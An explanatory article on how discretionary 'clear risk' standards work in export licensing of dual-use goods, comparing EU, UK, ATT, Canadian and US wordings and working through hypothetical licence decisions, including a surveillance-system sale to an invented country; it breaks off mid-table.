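# Discretionary risk standards in export licensing of dual-use technology

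## What a discretionary risk standard is and where it enters an export licence

Export controls are laws under which a government decides who abroad may receive sensitive goods, software and technology. They cover weapons and dual-use items. Dual-use items have both civilian and military or security uses, and include machine tools, lasers, chemical manufacturing equipment and some computers. Anyone who wants to export a controlled item needs a licence from the licensing authority, the ministry or agency that grants or refuses licences.

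A discretionary risk standard is a licensing test that requires an official to judge how likely misuse of an export is and how serious it would be. For example, the official may have to judge whether a foreign police force might use the equipment against protesters, or whether the buyer might pass it on to a weapons programme. Other licensing tests depend on a stated fact, such as whether a laser exceeds a given power. The best-known discretionary risk standard is the rule in the European Union and Britain that a government must refuse a licence where it finds a "clear risk" that the export might be used for internal repression. Two competent officials can read the same file and disagree about whether a risk is clear, so a government can come to refuse more or fewer exports without changing the test's wording.

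### One application, from exporter to decision

Suppose a British company wants to sell an instrument for analysing materials to a university laboratory in China. It first compares the instrument with the control lists. Britain derives its dual-use lists from international regimes, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which supplier states agree on what to control. Experts in the Export Control Joint Unit, which runs British licensing, check the company's technical specifications against the list entries. In 2025, 2,865 of the 15,010 decisions on standard individual licences were that no licence was needed, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

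An unlisted item may still need an export licence under a catch-all control, which applies because of the item's likely use or user. Britain has one such control for weapons of mass destruction and another for military end uses. The military control is aimed mainly at 17 embargoed destinations, including China. *Military end-use controls*, the UK Government's guidance for exporters, distinguishes between what exporters know and what officials have told them. An exporter who knows that unlisted spare parts will go into a military aircraft in one of those destinations must contact the government's export control unit. A broader branch of the control, in force since 2022, covers almost anything that may be used by those destinations' armed forces, police or security services, or by people working for them. It applies only once officials have informed the exporter in writing, and they may invoke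 it only if they judge that the export could lead to one of several listed consequences, such as a threat to national security or an act of internal repression. Medical supplies and ordinary consumer goods are exempt.

The guidance includes a case much like the company's. The laboratory declares that it will study new materials with no particular application in mind, but the university belongs to the state, and other teams there do military research and have access to the same equipment. If officials judge that those teams might use the instrument, they can require a licence even if the declared purpose is harmless. Officials therefore use discretion even in deciding whether the company needs a licence. The company may learn that it needs one only after it has applied, or after customs officers have detained the shipment.

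The company then submits documents describing the instrument, its quantity and value, its use and every party to the sale. It also attaches an undertaking signed by the end user, the person or body that will finally hold the item. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Standard individual export licences (SIELs)* states that no licence will be granted without supporting documents. EU governments apply a similar rule to arms exports and may grant a licence only on "reliable prior knowledge of end use". The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025) says an end-user certificate should at least identify the parties, the goods, their quantity or value, and their use. It says governments may also add terms such as a ban on re-export without their consent or the buyer's agreement to on-site inspections. These documents help, but they are promises from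 the party whose conduct is in doubt, so someone still has to decide whether to believe them.

In Britain, several departments share that work. The Department for Business and Trade sorts the application and runs its own checks before consulting the others. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office considers repression, the effect on peace and security, and breaches of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict. It draws on country desks, embassies, non-governmental organisations and credible press reports. The Ministry of Defence considers the danger to British and allied forces. These two ministries jointly lead on diversion, the risk that goods will reach an undesirable user or be put to an undesirable use. If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet to discuss it. The Secretary of State for Business and Trade makes the decision.

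All of them measure the application against the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which Anne-Marie Trevelyan (2021), in *Trade Policy Update*, announced to Parliament as trade secretary. There are eight:

1. Britain's international obligations
2. human rights and international humanitarian law
3. peace within the destination country
4. peace more widely
5. the national security of Britain and its allies
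6. the buyer country's international conduct
7. diversion
8. the recipient's economic capacity

Most applications succeed. In 2025, UK officials granted 10,414 standard individual export licences and refused 501. In another 1,226 cases the exporter withdrew the application or officials stopped it, typically for lack of information. The UK Government puts the refusal rate for individual licences of all kinds at 3.6%, but the rate is about 4.6% if applications that needed no licence are excluded from the total. Officials cited diversion in 437 of the 508 refusals and repression or serious violations of humanitarian law in only 35, though they often cite several grounds at once. The figures don't show how often officials considered repression and found the risk too low to refuse a licence.

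A standard individual licence allows one exporter to send a stated quantity of specified items to a named recipient, and it generally lasts two years. The holder must keep records of its shipments and comply with the licence's other terms, and the Export Control Joint Unit may amend, suspend or revoke the licence. British officials revoked four individual licences in 2025 and suspended two open licences, which allow multiple shipments, for exports to Israel. A refused applicant can appeal, but officials upheld the refusal in 87 of the 91 appeals they finalised that year.

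### Fixed rules and discretionary standards

This procedure mixes two kinds of legal test, fixed rules and standards. A stated fact, such as a chip's measured performance, settles a fixed rule with little judgement. The control lists are mostly fixed rules, while the criteria are mostly standards. Some tests lie in between, such as the American "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse an application unless the applicant overcomes the presumption.

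Comparisons of rules and standards usually start from *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992). Kaplow distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, whereas an adjudicator decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what they did. Rules therefore tend to take more effort to create, because someone must work out the answer in advance, while standards tend to take more effort to use, because each person affected and each adjudicator must work it out again.

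A little algebra makes the trade-off clearer. Let a rule cost R to write and r to apply in each case, and let a standard cost S and s, where R is larger than S and s is larger than r. Over n cases the rule is cheaper when

n × (s − r) > R − S.

So a rule pays where many similar cases arise, and a standard pays where cases are few or unlike one another. This leaves out mistakes, which matter a great deal in export licensing. A performance threshold will stop a powerful instrument bound for a hospital and let through a weaker one bound for a weapons laboratory. If the average cost of such errors is a under the rule and b under the standard, the condition becomes

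n × [(s + b) − (r + a)] > R − S.

If the rule's extra errors cost more than it saves in each application, the bracket is negative and the rule is not worthwhile however many cases there are. But the standard is not automatically better, because officials who judge case by case also make mistakes, and Kaplow points out that people are more likely to do what the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

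Licensing differs from Kaplow's model in that the official applies the standard before the goods leave. An exporter with a pending application therefore does not have to guess and risk punishment for guessing wrong, but it does face delay and uncertainty. On the newer of Britain's two licensing systems, officials completed 53% of standard individual applications within 20 working days in 2025, against a target of 70%. The UK Government attributes the pressure on licensing more to a rise in complex cases than to the number of applications, though the move to new software also slowed processing. Under the catch-all controls, exporters still risk punishment for guessing wrong, because they must decide for themselves whether what they know amounts to being "aware" of a military use.

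He also separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law should be. For example, the British criteria on peace and security list many factors, including the balance of forces in a region and the stability of borders, but they are still standards because they don't fix how much weight each factor gets. Trevelyan told Parliament that the government would not apply the criteria "mechanistically" and would consider each case on all the information available.

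### How criteria written for arms reach dual-use items

The EU's criteria belong to Common Position 2008/944/CFSP, which sets rules for exports of military technology and equipment. Member states apply the criteria when they decide their own licences. Dual-use items are not ordinarily military equipment, and a separate EU law, Regulation 2021/821, covers them. Article 6 of the Common Position links the two sets of rules, and the member states restated it in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025).

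Article 6 of the Common Position applies when an item is on the dual-use list in Annex I to the regulation and there are "serious grounds for believing" that the end user will be the armed forces, the internal security forces or a similar body in the destination country. Member states then treat the item as military technology under the Common Position, applying all eight criteria and their procedure for consulting one another.

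Officials therefore judge first who will hold the item, and then what that holder might do with it. If a firm wants to export a listed thermal camera to a national police force, the arms criteria apply. If the buyer is a mining company, they do not apply through Article 6 unless officials have serious grounds for believing that the police will be the real user. Whether the criteria apply can also depend on what counts as a "similar" body. A state-owned telecommunications company that runs monitoring equipment for the security services would be a hard case. Unlisted items fall outside Article 6 whoever buys them.

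Britain has no equivalent step. Trevelyan applied the criteria to all goods, software and technology "subject to control for strategic reasons", so officials assess a machine tool for a private factory under the same eight headings as a missile for an air force. They still consider the buyer's identity as evidence about risk. Because the criteria apply so widely, some fit certain goods poorly. Criterion Eight concerns whether a purchase would seriously undermine a poor country's economy or development, taking into account its military spending. This has little bearing on a laboratory instrument. Officials did not rely on Criterion Eight to refuse any individual licence between 2023 and 2025.

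### Three ways a standard can shift

A government can change how its standard works in practice by amending the text, revising the guidance, or deciding licence applications differently under the same text and guidance.

When Britain replaced its export licensing criteria in 2021, it extended the repression test to items that might "facilitate" repression, as the law firm Steptoe noted at the time in *UK announces measures to rework export control regime*. Under the new peace and security criteria, the government refuses a licence only where it finds a clear risk that the items would "overall" undermine peace. The UK Government called this a "more holistic assessment". It lets officials weigh an export's expected benefits for peace against its harms, which could make refusal less likely. A single amendment can therefore widen one ground for refusal while narrowing another. The Export Control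 Joint Unit's *NTE 2021/14* (2021) announced that the same package would add China to the destinations subject to the military catch-all control.

Guidance tells officials or exporters how to interpret a text without changing it. The EU's guide for licensing officials is the fullest example. It is meant to increase consistency between governments, but the Council of the European Union describes it as a summary of best practices rather than instructions, and adds that member states are "fully entitled to apply their own interpretations". In Britain the distinction between text and guidance is less clear, because the criteria are themselves guidance under section 9 of the Export Control Act 2002. A minister can replace them with immediate effect through a statement to Parliament. In practice they serve as the text, because officials apply them, and documents such as the notes on military end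 use explain the controls around them. The UK Government revised those notes in May 2026, adding worked examples and updating the list of the types of goods that the control most often affects.

A change in decisions alone is much harder to identify, as the British refusal figures illustrate. The figures below all come from years when the 2021 criteria were in force, and one refusal may appear in several rows.

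| Recorded ground for refusing an individual licence | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression or serious violations of humanitarian law (Criterion Two) | 22 | 39 | 35 |
| Peace and security (Criterion Four) | 3 | 6 | 45 |
| National security (Criterion Five) | 175 | 180 | 113 |
| Diversion (Criterion Seven) | 321 | 486 | 437 |
| Military end-use catch-all | 447 | 296 | 194 |

Refusals on Criterion Four rose more than sevenfold in a year, but the totals alone are not enough to tell why. Officials may have begun to read the criterion more strictly, or started recording it for applications they would have refused anyway on other grounds. It is also possible that a conflict worsened or that exporters sent in a batch of similar applications.

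Narrowing a ground for refusal means reading it so that fewer exports fall under it, and widening means reading it so that more do. The reading has changed if the same application, with the same evidence about the same buyer, would have received a different answer before. If a police force fires on a crowd and officials then refuse it equipment they would have licensed a month earlier, the facts have changed but the reading may not have. If officials decide to count only proven past misuse by the same police unit as evidence, they have narrowed the ground, even if refusals rise that year because more police units have a record of misuse.

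Neither word implies a fault. New facts can justify interpreting the standard differently as well as reaching a different result. If officials learn that security forces track dissidents with a type of sensor previously thought harmless, they have good reason to treat such sensors as potential tools of repression everywhere. They might also learn that a feared misuse is technically impracticable and stop refusing licences because of it.

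## Writing the standard and choosing its words

The wording of a ground for refusal partly determines how far officials can narrow or widen it. One sentence of the EU's Criterion Two, on human rights and humanitarian law, contains nearly every choice a drafter has to make. In the version the Council of the European Union adopted in April 2025, member states must "deny an export licence if there is a clear risk" that the equipment "might be used to commit or facilitate internal repression". The sentence sets whether refusal is compulsory, which harms count, how serious they must be and how closely the item must be connected to them. Less plainly, it also sets how likely the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and who decides.

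### Refusal, harm and the link to the item

That sentence makes refusal compulsory, but Criterion Two is less strict about a country's general record. Where UN, EU or Council of Europe bodies have established serious human rights violations in a destination, member states need only "exercise special caution and vigilance". Canadian law once gave the minister similar discretion. In parliamentary testimony carried by openparliament.ca, a witness said that a minister who had considered the required factors "could basically authorize exports anywhere". Parliament then added a clause under which the minister "shall not" issue a permit if the risk is substantial.

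Someone still has to find that the risk exists before such a duty applies. Under the criteria that Trevelyan announced in 2021, the British government refuses a licence "if it determines there is a clear risk". The EU wording is only "if there is". On paper, a risk can be clear under the EU criterion even if the exporting government denies it, whereas the British criterion makes the government's own finding part of the test. Canada also leaves the finding to a minister. In its *Memorandum for Information*, Global Affairs Canada advised the foreign minister that the law gave the minister "broad discretion" as long as decisions were not arbitrary or based on irrelevant considerations.

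In Criterion Two, internal repression includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention. For many other harms, officials must also decide whether an act is serious. The Council of the European Union advises in its guide for licensing officials that a human rights violation can be serious without being systematic or widespread, and leaves the final assessment to member states. Under the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), a global agreement on exports of conventional weapons, several governments count any breach of a peremptory norm (a rule that no state may set aside, such as the ban on torture) as serious, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024). These governments expect the threshold to be higher for other rights. A government could therefore narrow its ground for refusal by raising the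 threshold for seriousness, without changing its view of how likely misuse is.

The words "commit or facilitate" set the link between the item and the harm, and "facilitate" matters most for dual-use items. Police can use a thermal camera to find people whom they then detain unlawfully, even though the camera itself injures no one. Governments that answered the ATT working group's questions interpreted "facilitate" in different ways. Some consider whether the arms would make "a significant contribution" to a violation, while others consider whether the arms would make a violation easier, even if only because their presence intimidates people. Officials who look for a significant contribution would probably license ordinary office computers for an interior ministry that jails dissidents, but officials who count anything that makes the ministry's work easier might not.

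The 2025 amendment added "commit or facilitate" to the EU test, and explicit references to gender-based violence and to violence against women and children. It may have changed the text more than the practice, since the Council treats gender-based violence in its guide as already covered by Criterion Two. The edition of the guide that the Council endorsed on the same day as the amendment still describes such violence as "not explicitly mentioned in the Common Position", although the amendment added that mention.

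### Five wordings compared

Of the five tests compared here, only the EU and British ones cover dual-use items. The ATT covers conventional arms, their ammunition and their parts. The duty to refuse in the Government of Canada's *Export and Import Permits Act* (1985) covers "arms, ammunition, implements or munitions of war". For other controlled goods, the minister may consider threats to Canada's own security but does not have the same duty to refuse.

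The American wording comes from a presidential directive, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on United States Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (2023). Under its central test, officials refused a transfer if they judged it "more likely than not" that the recipient would use the arms for listed atrocities (quoted in McBrien 2023, in Lawfare). The Arms Control Association's *New U.S. Arms Policy Boosts Human Rights Focus* pointed out that the directive was "not binding in itself".

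It is also no longer in force. President Trump rescinded it on 14 March 2025 and reinstated his 2018 policy on 9 April, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Conventional Arms Transfer Policy (CAT Policy)*. The Washington Times (2023) reported that before the directive, the United States needed evidence that the buyer would use the weapons to harm citizens. If that description is accurate, the reversal has probably reduced the number of transfers American officials must refuse.

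| Text | Likelihood | Link to the harm | Main harms | Who decides, and the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Criterion Two, as amended in 2025 | "clear risk" | equipment "might be used to commit or facilitate" it | Repression, serious human rights violations, serious gender-based violence, serious violations of humanitarian law | Member states "shall" deny if "there is" such a risk |
| British Criterion Two, 2021 | "clear risk" | items "might be used to commit or facilitate" it | Repression, serious violations of humanitarian law | Government will not grant "if it determines" such a risk |
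| ATT, Article 7 | "overriding risk" | arms "could be used to commit or facilitate" it | Harm to peace and security, serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism, organised crime | State "shall not authorize" if it "determines" such a risk |
| Canada's Act | "substantial risk" | export "would result in" it | As in the ATT, plus serious gender-based violence | Minister "shall not issue" a permit if "he or she determines" such a risk |
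| US directive, 2023 (rescinded) | "more likely than not" | arms "will be used" to commit it, facilitate it or "aggravate risks" of it | Genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and other abuses | No transfer where "the United States assesses" this |

Small differences in the table can decide a case. Serious gender-based violence is a ground for refusal in its own right in the EU and Canada. British officials "take account of" that risk only when they consider repression or violations of humanitarian law. The treaty has a similar arrangement, which Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues (2016), in *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment*, call "a slightly messy compromise". A state must consider gender-based violence, but it must refuse only if the violence also falls under another heading, such as a serious violation of human rights law.

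The choice of verb also affects how broad a standard is. A Canadian minister must consider whether someone "could" use the arms for harm, but must refuse the export only if there is a substantial risk that it "would" result in harm. The refusal clause was broader when Chrystia Freeland, then foreign minister, announced it in February 2018. WorldECR (2018) reported that she spoke of a substantial risk that the goods "could be used" to violate human rights.

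### "Clear risk" and "might"

The repression criterion combines "clear risk", which sounds demanding, with "might", which is easily met because almost any buyer might misuse almost anything. In its guide for licensing officials, the Council says this combination "requires a lower burden of evidence" than a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for repression. Criterion Four of the Common Position, on regional peace, supports this reading. It requires member states to refuse if there is a clear risk that the recipient "would use" the equipment aggressively against another country, so the drafters had a stronger verb available and did not choose it for repression. But the guide is inconsistent. Its passage on humanitarian law refers to the risk that an export "will be used" for serious violations, although that criterion also has "might".

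Officials can still understand the combination in two ways. Let p be the chance that the end user misuses the item. Officials cannot observe p, so they have to estimate it from evidence.

On a probability reading, "clear" refers to the size of p. Officials refuse when their best estimate reaches a threshold t, and "might" is a reason to set t fairly low:

best estimate of p ≥ t.

On a confidence reading, "clear" refers to how sure officials are that a real risk exists. Suppose a risk counts as real if p is above a small floor f. Officials refuse when the probability that p is above the floor reaches a required level of confidence c:

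Pr(p > f) ≥ c.

On this reading, "might" is a reason to set f low and "clear" is a reason to set c high. This seems the better account of the words, since each bears on a separate quantity, whereas on the probability reading "clear" is a reason to raise t and "might" is a reason to lower it. The Council's remark about evidence is true on both readings, so it doesn't favor either. On the probability reading, a lower t is easier to reach, and on the other, it is easier to prove that misuse is a real possibility than that it is likely.

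Under the confidence reading, if the floor, f, is very low, officials would have to refuse a licence whenever good evidence establishes even a 2% chance of misuse, which would rule out a great deal of trade with ordinary police forces. None of the five texts gives a figure for f. Trevelyan did tell Parliament that Britain would not refuse a licence because of a "purely theoretical risk", which puts f above zero but doesn't settle how far above.

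### "Overriding risk" in the Arms Trade Treaty

Under Article 7 of the ATT, an exporting state assesses whether the arms would "contribute to or undermine peace and security" and whether someone could use them for the listed violations. It then considers measures that might reduce the risk, such as on-site checks or training for the buyer's forces. If an "overriding risk" remains, the state must refuse the export.

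The negotiators arrived at the phrase "overriding risk" late. According to the drafting history by Casey-Maslen and colleagues, a July 2011 text would have barred transfers that carried a "substantial risk" of certain harms. In the draft of 3 July 2012, a substantial risk of serious violations of international law created an "overriding presumption against authorization", so "overriding" described how hard it should be to approve the export. By 26 July the presumption had disappeared, and "overriding" described the risk itself. Several states tried to restore "substantial" or a similar word. At least one influential state resisted because it wanted to be able to arm governments under pressure, and in some cases armed groups, despite the risk of misuse.

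States disagree about what kind of test an "overriding" risk sets. On one view it is a balancing test, and a state refuses an export only if the risk outweighs what the arms would contribute to peace and security. Casey-Maslen and colleagues note in their commentary that the dictionary meaning of "overriding" supports this view. Also, if the test were only a threshold of harm, states would not need to assess the contribution to peace. Clapham, who co-wrote the commentary, has objected elsewhere that such reasoning comes close to saying that the end justifies the means.

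On the other view, the test is a threshold. When New Zealand ratified the treaty, it declared that it would treat an overriding risk as a "substantial risk". Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they must refuse when a listed harm is more likely than not to occur even after mitigation. Governments gave the working group similarly varied answers, including "clear risk", "high" potential and "very likely". The treaty's wording fits a balancing test better, but states' declared practice is closer to a threshold. Casey-Maslen and colleagues think the threshold view could in time become authoritative if enough states keep to it.

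A separate dispute concerns Article 6, which prohibits a transfer outright if the state has "knowledge" that the buyer would use the arms in genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that knowledge should include whatever a state "can normally be expected to know" from information reasonably available to it. Other participants in the working group's discussions held that the treaty requires at least actual knowledge. An actual-knowledge standard would give a government a reason not to investigate its customers closely, whereas the Red Cross standard would require it to seek information.

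### Two applications under each wording

In this invented example, a government receives two applications to export armoured vehicles. In both cases, officials fear that the buyer will use the vehicles to kill civilians on a scale grave enough to count under all five texts, but they do not have the knowledge that would trigger Article 6.

One buyer is a national police force. Inspectors have followed up on 200 comparable deliveries and found misuse in 30, so officials estimate the chance of misuse at 15%. With that much evidence, the margin of error is only about five percentage points.

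The other buyer is a new border unit with no record. A single unconfirmed report claims that its commanders plan to attack a minority. Officials put the chance of misuse at 90% if the report is true and at zero if it is false. They think there are two chances in three that it is true, so their estimate is

(2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 0%) = 60%.

For the confidence reading, assume that officials must be 80% sure that the chance of misuse is above 5%.

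| Wording and reading | Police force: 15%, well evidenced | Border unit: 60%, poorly evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear risk" and "might": probability reading, threshold of 50% | May license | Must refuse |
| "Clear risk" and "might": probability reading, threshold of 10% | Must refuse | Must refuse |
| "Clear risk" and "might": confidence reading | Must refuse | May license |
| "Overriding risk": more likely than not | May license | Must refuse |
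| "Overriding risk": balance | Depends on the benefit to peace | Depends on the benefit to peace |
| "Overriding risk": "substantial risk" | Open | Open |
| Canada's "substantial risk": ministry's 2021 reading | Probably may license | Open |
| Canada's "substantial risk": Freeland's 2018 description | Open | Must refuse |
| US "more likely than not" | May license, with one doubt | Must refuse |

The EU and British wording can lead to opposite results depending on how officials read it. With a 50% threshold, the police force gets its vehicles and the border unit does not. On the confidence reading, the results are reversed, because officials are practically certain that the police force poses a real risk but only 67% sure that the border unit does. The 50% threshold is the hardest to defend because it would turn "might" into "probably will". Without it, officials in the table would refuse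 the police force on either reading. But a 20% threshold would be easier to reconcile with "might", and it would still allow the sale to the police. The wording requires refusal once officials find a clear risk, but it does not settle whether either buyer poses one.

Canada's experience shows that people can read the same phrase very differently. Freeland said that officials would need "a high level of confidence" that exports would not be used for abuses. This reading puts the burden on the buyer, so the border unit fails because nobody can be confident that it would not commit abuses with the exports. The police force could pass or fail, depending on whether officials consider 85% confidence high.

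In 2021 Global Affairs Canada told a parliamentary committee, in its *Inquiry of Ministry*, that the risk must be "well-grounded in the evidence" and rest on more than suspicion. It added that the threshold is usually met when harm is more likely than not, and that harm need not be "highly likely". In the border unit case, the probability of harm is above 50%, but a single unconfirmed report may be only suspicion. An earlier consultation text from the ministry had set a stricter condition, that "compelling evidence" should connect the item to the harm. Under that wording, officials would probably license the border unit.

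The American test comes closest to a fixed rule. A 15% chance is below one half and a 60% chance is above it, so the results follow once officials accept the estimates. The doubt about the police force comes from the words "aggravate risks". Selling the vehicles might be more likely than not to raise the risk of killings even if killings remain unlikely, and an official who took that view would refuse the sale.

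Mitigation can also change the result. The ATT and Canada's Act both require decision-makers to consider it before they judge the remaining risk. If inspections and training reduced the border unit's chance of misuse, assuming the report is true, from 90% to 60%, the overall estimate would fall to 40%. Switzerland would then no longer have to refuse. Casey-Maslen and colleagues advise caution about such calculations because training takes time to work. Promised inspections may also be impossible to carry out. Global Affairs Canada acknowledged in 2021 that its inspectors could examine a Canadian exporter's records but not the foreign buyer's.

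### For and against open wording

The main argument for open wording is that buyers differ in ways that no drafter can list. The Council points out that armies take part in repression in many states but have no such record in others, so no single rule about armies would suit every state. Facts also change after drafting. The EU definition of repression is expressly incomplete, so officials can apply it to methods of persecution that nobody had thought of when ministers agreed the text. Open wording also makes agreement easier. The ATT's negotiators couldn't agree on "substantial risk", and "overriding risk" allowed states with different policies to accept the same article.

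People outside government can't tell what an open test requires. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the government's definition of "substantial risk" had been "opaque" from 2017 to 2021, and that the definitions seemed to become clearer or murkier with each new controversy. Critics also can't easily show that officials have narrowed such a test, because nobody wrote down the threshold.

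The ATT Monitor, a civil-society project that follows the treaty, argues that a specific threshold would make decisions more consistent. Casey-Maslen and colleagues agree, but regard this as an argument about policy rather than about what the treaty means. A numerical threshold would help less than it seems to, because the estimates of 15% and 60% are themselves judgements. An official who wanted to approve the border unit could put the chance that the report is correct at one in two instead of two in three, which would lower the estimate from 60% to 45% and remove the duty to refuse.

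A drafter can fix some parts of a test and leave others open. In the example, the border unit's result depends largely on what officials should do when the evidence is thin, which none of the five texts specifies. The drafter could add one sentence requiring them to refuse, approve or wait for better information. British officials already wait in practice, stopping an application when the exporter has not supplied enough detail. With the added sentence, officials could still use their judgment about unfamiliar buyers and new kinds of misuse, but they could no longer treat missing evidence as a reason for approval in one case and for refusal in the next.

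## Assessing an application for clear risk

An EU official who has settled what "clear risk" means must still decide whether the evidence about a particular buyer shows such a risk. The Council of the European Union sets out the steps in its guide for licensing officials, last revised in April 2025. The guide lists the facts to look for but seldom specifies how much weight to give them. A hypothetical application shows how much this leaves to the official.

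A European company wants to sell a network-monitoring system to the interior ministry of Ruritania, an imaginary country. The system connects to the national internet backbone, searches the traffic for particular people and maps who communicates with whom. An appendix to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explains that the EU's dual-use list covers such systems. Because the buyer belongs to the internal security forces, Article 6 of the Common Position applies the arms criteria to the sale, including the repression test.

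The file contains these facts:

- Four years ago, before an election, the ministry's state security directorate used a similar system to find protest organisers. Police held 40 of them for weeks without charge, and the UN human rights office documented the detentions. That system stopped working when its supplier withdrew support.
- A new government took office two years ago. It admitted UN monitors to the prisons and prosecuted two officers, one of whom a court convicted.
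- Last year a local human rights group reported that police had read three journalists' messages and then arrested them. The ministry denies this, and nobody has confirmed it.
- The new system would go to a cybercrime directorate that the ministry set up 18 months ago. A third of its staff came from state security, and the two directorates share a data centre.
- The ministry has signed an undertaking that only the cybercrime directorate will use the system, and only with a court warrant. It will allow one inspection a year.
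- Ruritania holds its next election in nine months.

Lind and Moreau, two careful officials in different member states, assess this application. Both treat "clear risk" as a matter of probability and would refuse a licence at a 20% chance of misuse, but Lind grants the licence and Moreau refuses it.

### The ministry's record and the unit that will use the system

The Council advises officials to examine the past and present record of the end user and the country, including whether the government punishes abuses, cooperates with UN bodies and allows independent monitoring. All member states can read EU ambassadors' reports on each country, and officials can add material from the UN, local groups and their own embassies. Lind and Moreau therefore work from much the same information.

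Both begin with the 40 detentions. The UN human rights office is one of the bodies whose findings call for special caution, even if it never used the word "serious". Officials may find serious violations that no such body has established, so the unconfirmed report about the journalists can count too.

They then have to decide whether two episodes, three years apart and under different governments, form a pattern. The Council writes that isolated incidents are "not necessarily indicative of the recipient country's attitude" and may not be enough to justify refusal, but that a pattern of violations, or a failure to punish them, should cause "serious concern". This passage concerns only international humanitarian law. *Exporting Arms and Criterion 2c* (Baig, 2020) recounts how Britain relied on the idea in that context in 2020, when it decided to resume licensing arms that Saudi Arabia might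 use in Yemen.

Unlike the guidance on humanitarian law, the guidance on repression has no passage about patterns of violations, and even a violation that is not widespread can count as serious. The difference makes some sense. An air force at war may carry out thousands of strikes, so one unlawful strike is weak evidence of its policy, but when a ministry detains 40 organisers for weeks, somebody senior has probably approved it. An official who required a pattern before refusing on grounds of repression would narrow the criterion. Even for humanitarian law, the Council doesn't say how many incidents make a pattern or how similar they must be.

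Lind sees one proven episode under a former government and one allegation. Moreau notices that both involve the same method, with police reading private messages and then arresting critics. Lind thinks there is a 40% chance that state security would misuse the new system if it got hold of it, and Moreau thinks 60%.

The declared user, however, is the cybercrime directorate, not state security. The Council tells officials to establish which branch of the security forces will receive an item, what that branch does and whether it has taken part in repression. The directorate has a clean record but is only 18 months old. Officials must decide whether to judge such a unit by its own short history, by the ministry it belongs to or by the previous conduct of its staff. Lind and Moreau both look at the directorate's staff and managers, and both put the chance that the directorate itself will misuse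 the system at 5%.

### Whether the system is usable for repression

Officials should judge realistically whether an item could be used as a tool of repression. That judgement is easy in this case, since state security has already used a similar system that way, and the Council names surveillance equipment among the items that can have "a strong role in facilitating repression". A server with no monitoring software would be harder to judge, because the ministry could use it for surveillance or for its payroll.

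The company offers to switch off the function that maps people's contacts. Officials then have to decide whether to assess the system as delivered or as the ministry could later modify it, and the Council gives no instruction on this. If the ministry's engineers could restore the function with a software key, the offer does little to reduce the risk. If only the company could restore it, the offer reduces the risk more, though police could still search for individuals by name.

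Some governments would never reach this step. The Council notes that a member state with stricter national policies may refuse a licence to a country with continuous and systematic violations, whatever the item is.

### Old evidence, coming events and reforms

The Council advises officials to give particular weight to the current situation, because a state may have changed its practices. It also warns that the passage of time alone since a well-known episode of repression is not a reliable sign that the risk has gone. There is no cut-off date for old evidence, so an official could follow both pieces of advice and treat the four-year-old detentions as either nearly decisive or nearly irrelevant.

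The age of the earlier operation matters less than what has changed since. Lind points to the new ministers, who have reason to distance themselves from their predecessors. Moreau replies that the courts convicted only one officer and that most of the people who ran the operation are probably still in their posts. Both points are reasonable, and the file lacks the staff records that would settle the matter.

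Officials should also consider trends and future events that could lead to repression, and the Council's example is a forthcoming election. It doesn't say how far ahead to look. Suppose a buyer has a 5% chance of starting to misuse a system in any given year, independently of other years. The chance that it does so within two years is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%,

and within ten years it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

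With a threshold of 20%, an official would approve the sale if they considered only the two years for which a licence might be valid, but would refuse it if they considered the equipment's working life. The longer period fits the purpose of the test better, because the buyer keeps the equipment after the licence expires. But forecasts of a country's politics ten years ahead are poor, and almost any buyer would fail if officials looked far enough ahead. Lind and Moreau both look three years ahead.

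Reforms can count in the buyer's favour. Officials should consider whether the state has accepted outside monitoring and acted on the findings, whether a change of government gives confidence in a change of policy, and whether reform programmes are under way. The Council says only that such steps "may lead to the possibility of a more positive assessment". It doesn't say whether officials should give credit for reforms that a government has announced but not yet carried out. Both officials give Ruritania credit for admitting monitors and prosecuting officers, but Moreau gives less because the monitors visited prisons and never saw the data centre.

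### Diversion inside the ministry

The Council counts three things as diversion: goods crossing a border to a forbidden buyer, goods being diverted within a country, and the same holder using an item for a new purpose. For diversion within a country, it suggests asking whether the stated user has a legitimate need for the item, whether the security branches buy their equipment separately, and whether officials would license the same item to another branch.

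Lind and Moreau would both refuse to license the system to state security. The cybercrime directorate, however, needs it to investigate online fraud. The remaining risk is that state security gains access anyway, which in a shared data centre might take only a new user account.

The ministry's undertaking is meant to prevent this. The Council's list of optional terms for end-user certificates includes promises not to pass goods to an unauthorised user inside the country and to use them in line with human rights law. The Council also warns that certificates cannot replace a full risk assessment. Officials must otherwise judge for themselves how far to trust a promise, guided partly by the buyer's past conduct and the chance that anyone would notice a breach.

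Lind finds that for ten years the ministry has kept its promises not to re-export European police radios. She adds that a court must issue a warrant for each search, which creates a record outside the ministry. She puts the chance that state security gains access at 15%. Moreau gives the ministry's record on radios little weight, because an inspector can count radios but can't see who has borrowed a password. He also notes that state security has lost its own system and that an election is coming. He puts the chance at 50%.

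### Where the two officials part

Let u be the chance that the cybercrime directorate misuses the system itself, d the chance that state security gains access, and m the chance that state security misuses the system if it does. If misuse by one directorate doesn't make misuse by the other more likely, the overall chance of misuse is

p = u + (1 − u) × d × m.

Both officials set u at 5%. The table shows their results and how Lind's would change if she adopted one of Moreau's estimates at a time.

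| Estimates | Access by state security (d) | Misuse after access (m) | Overall chance | Decision at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
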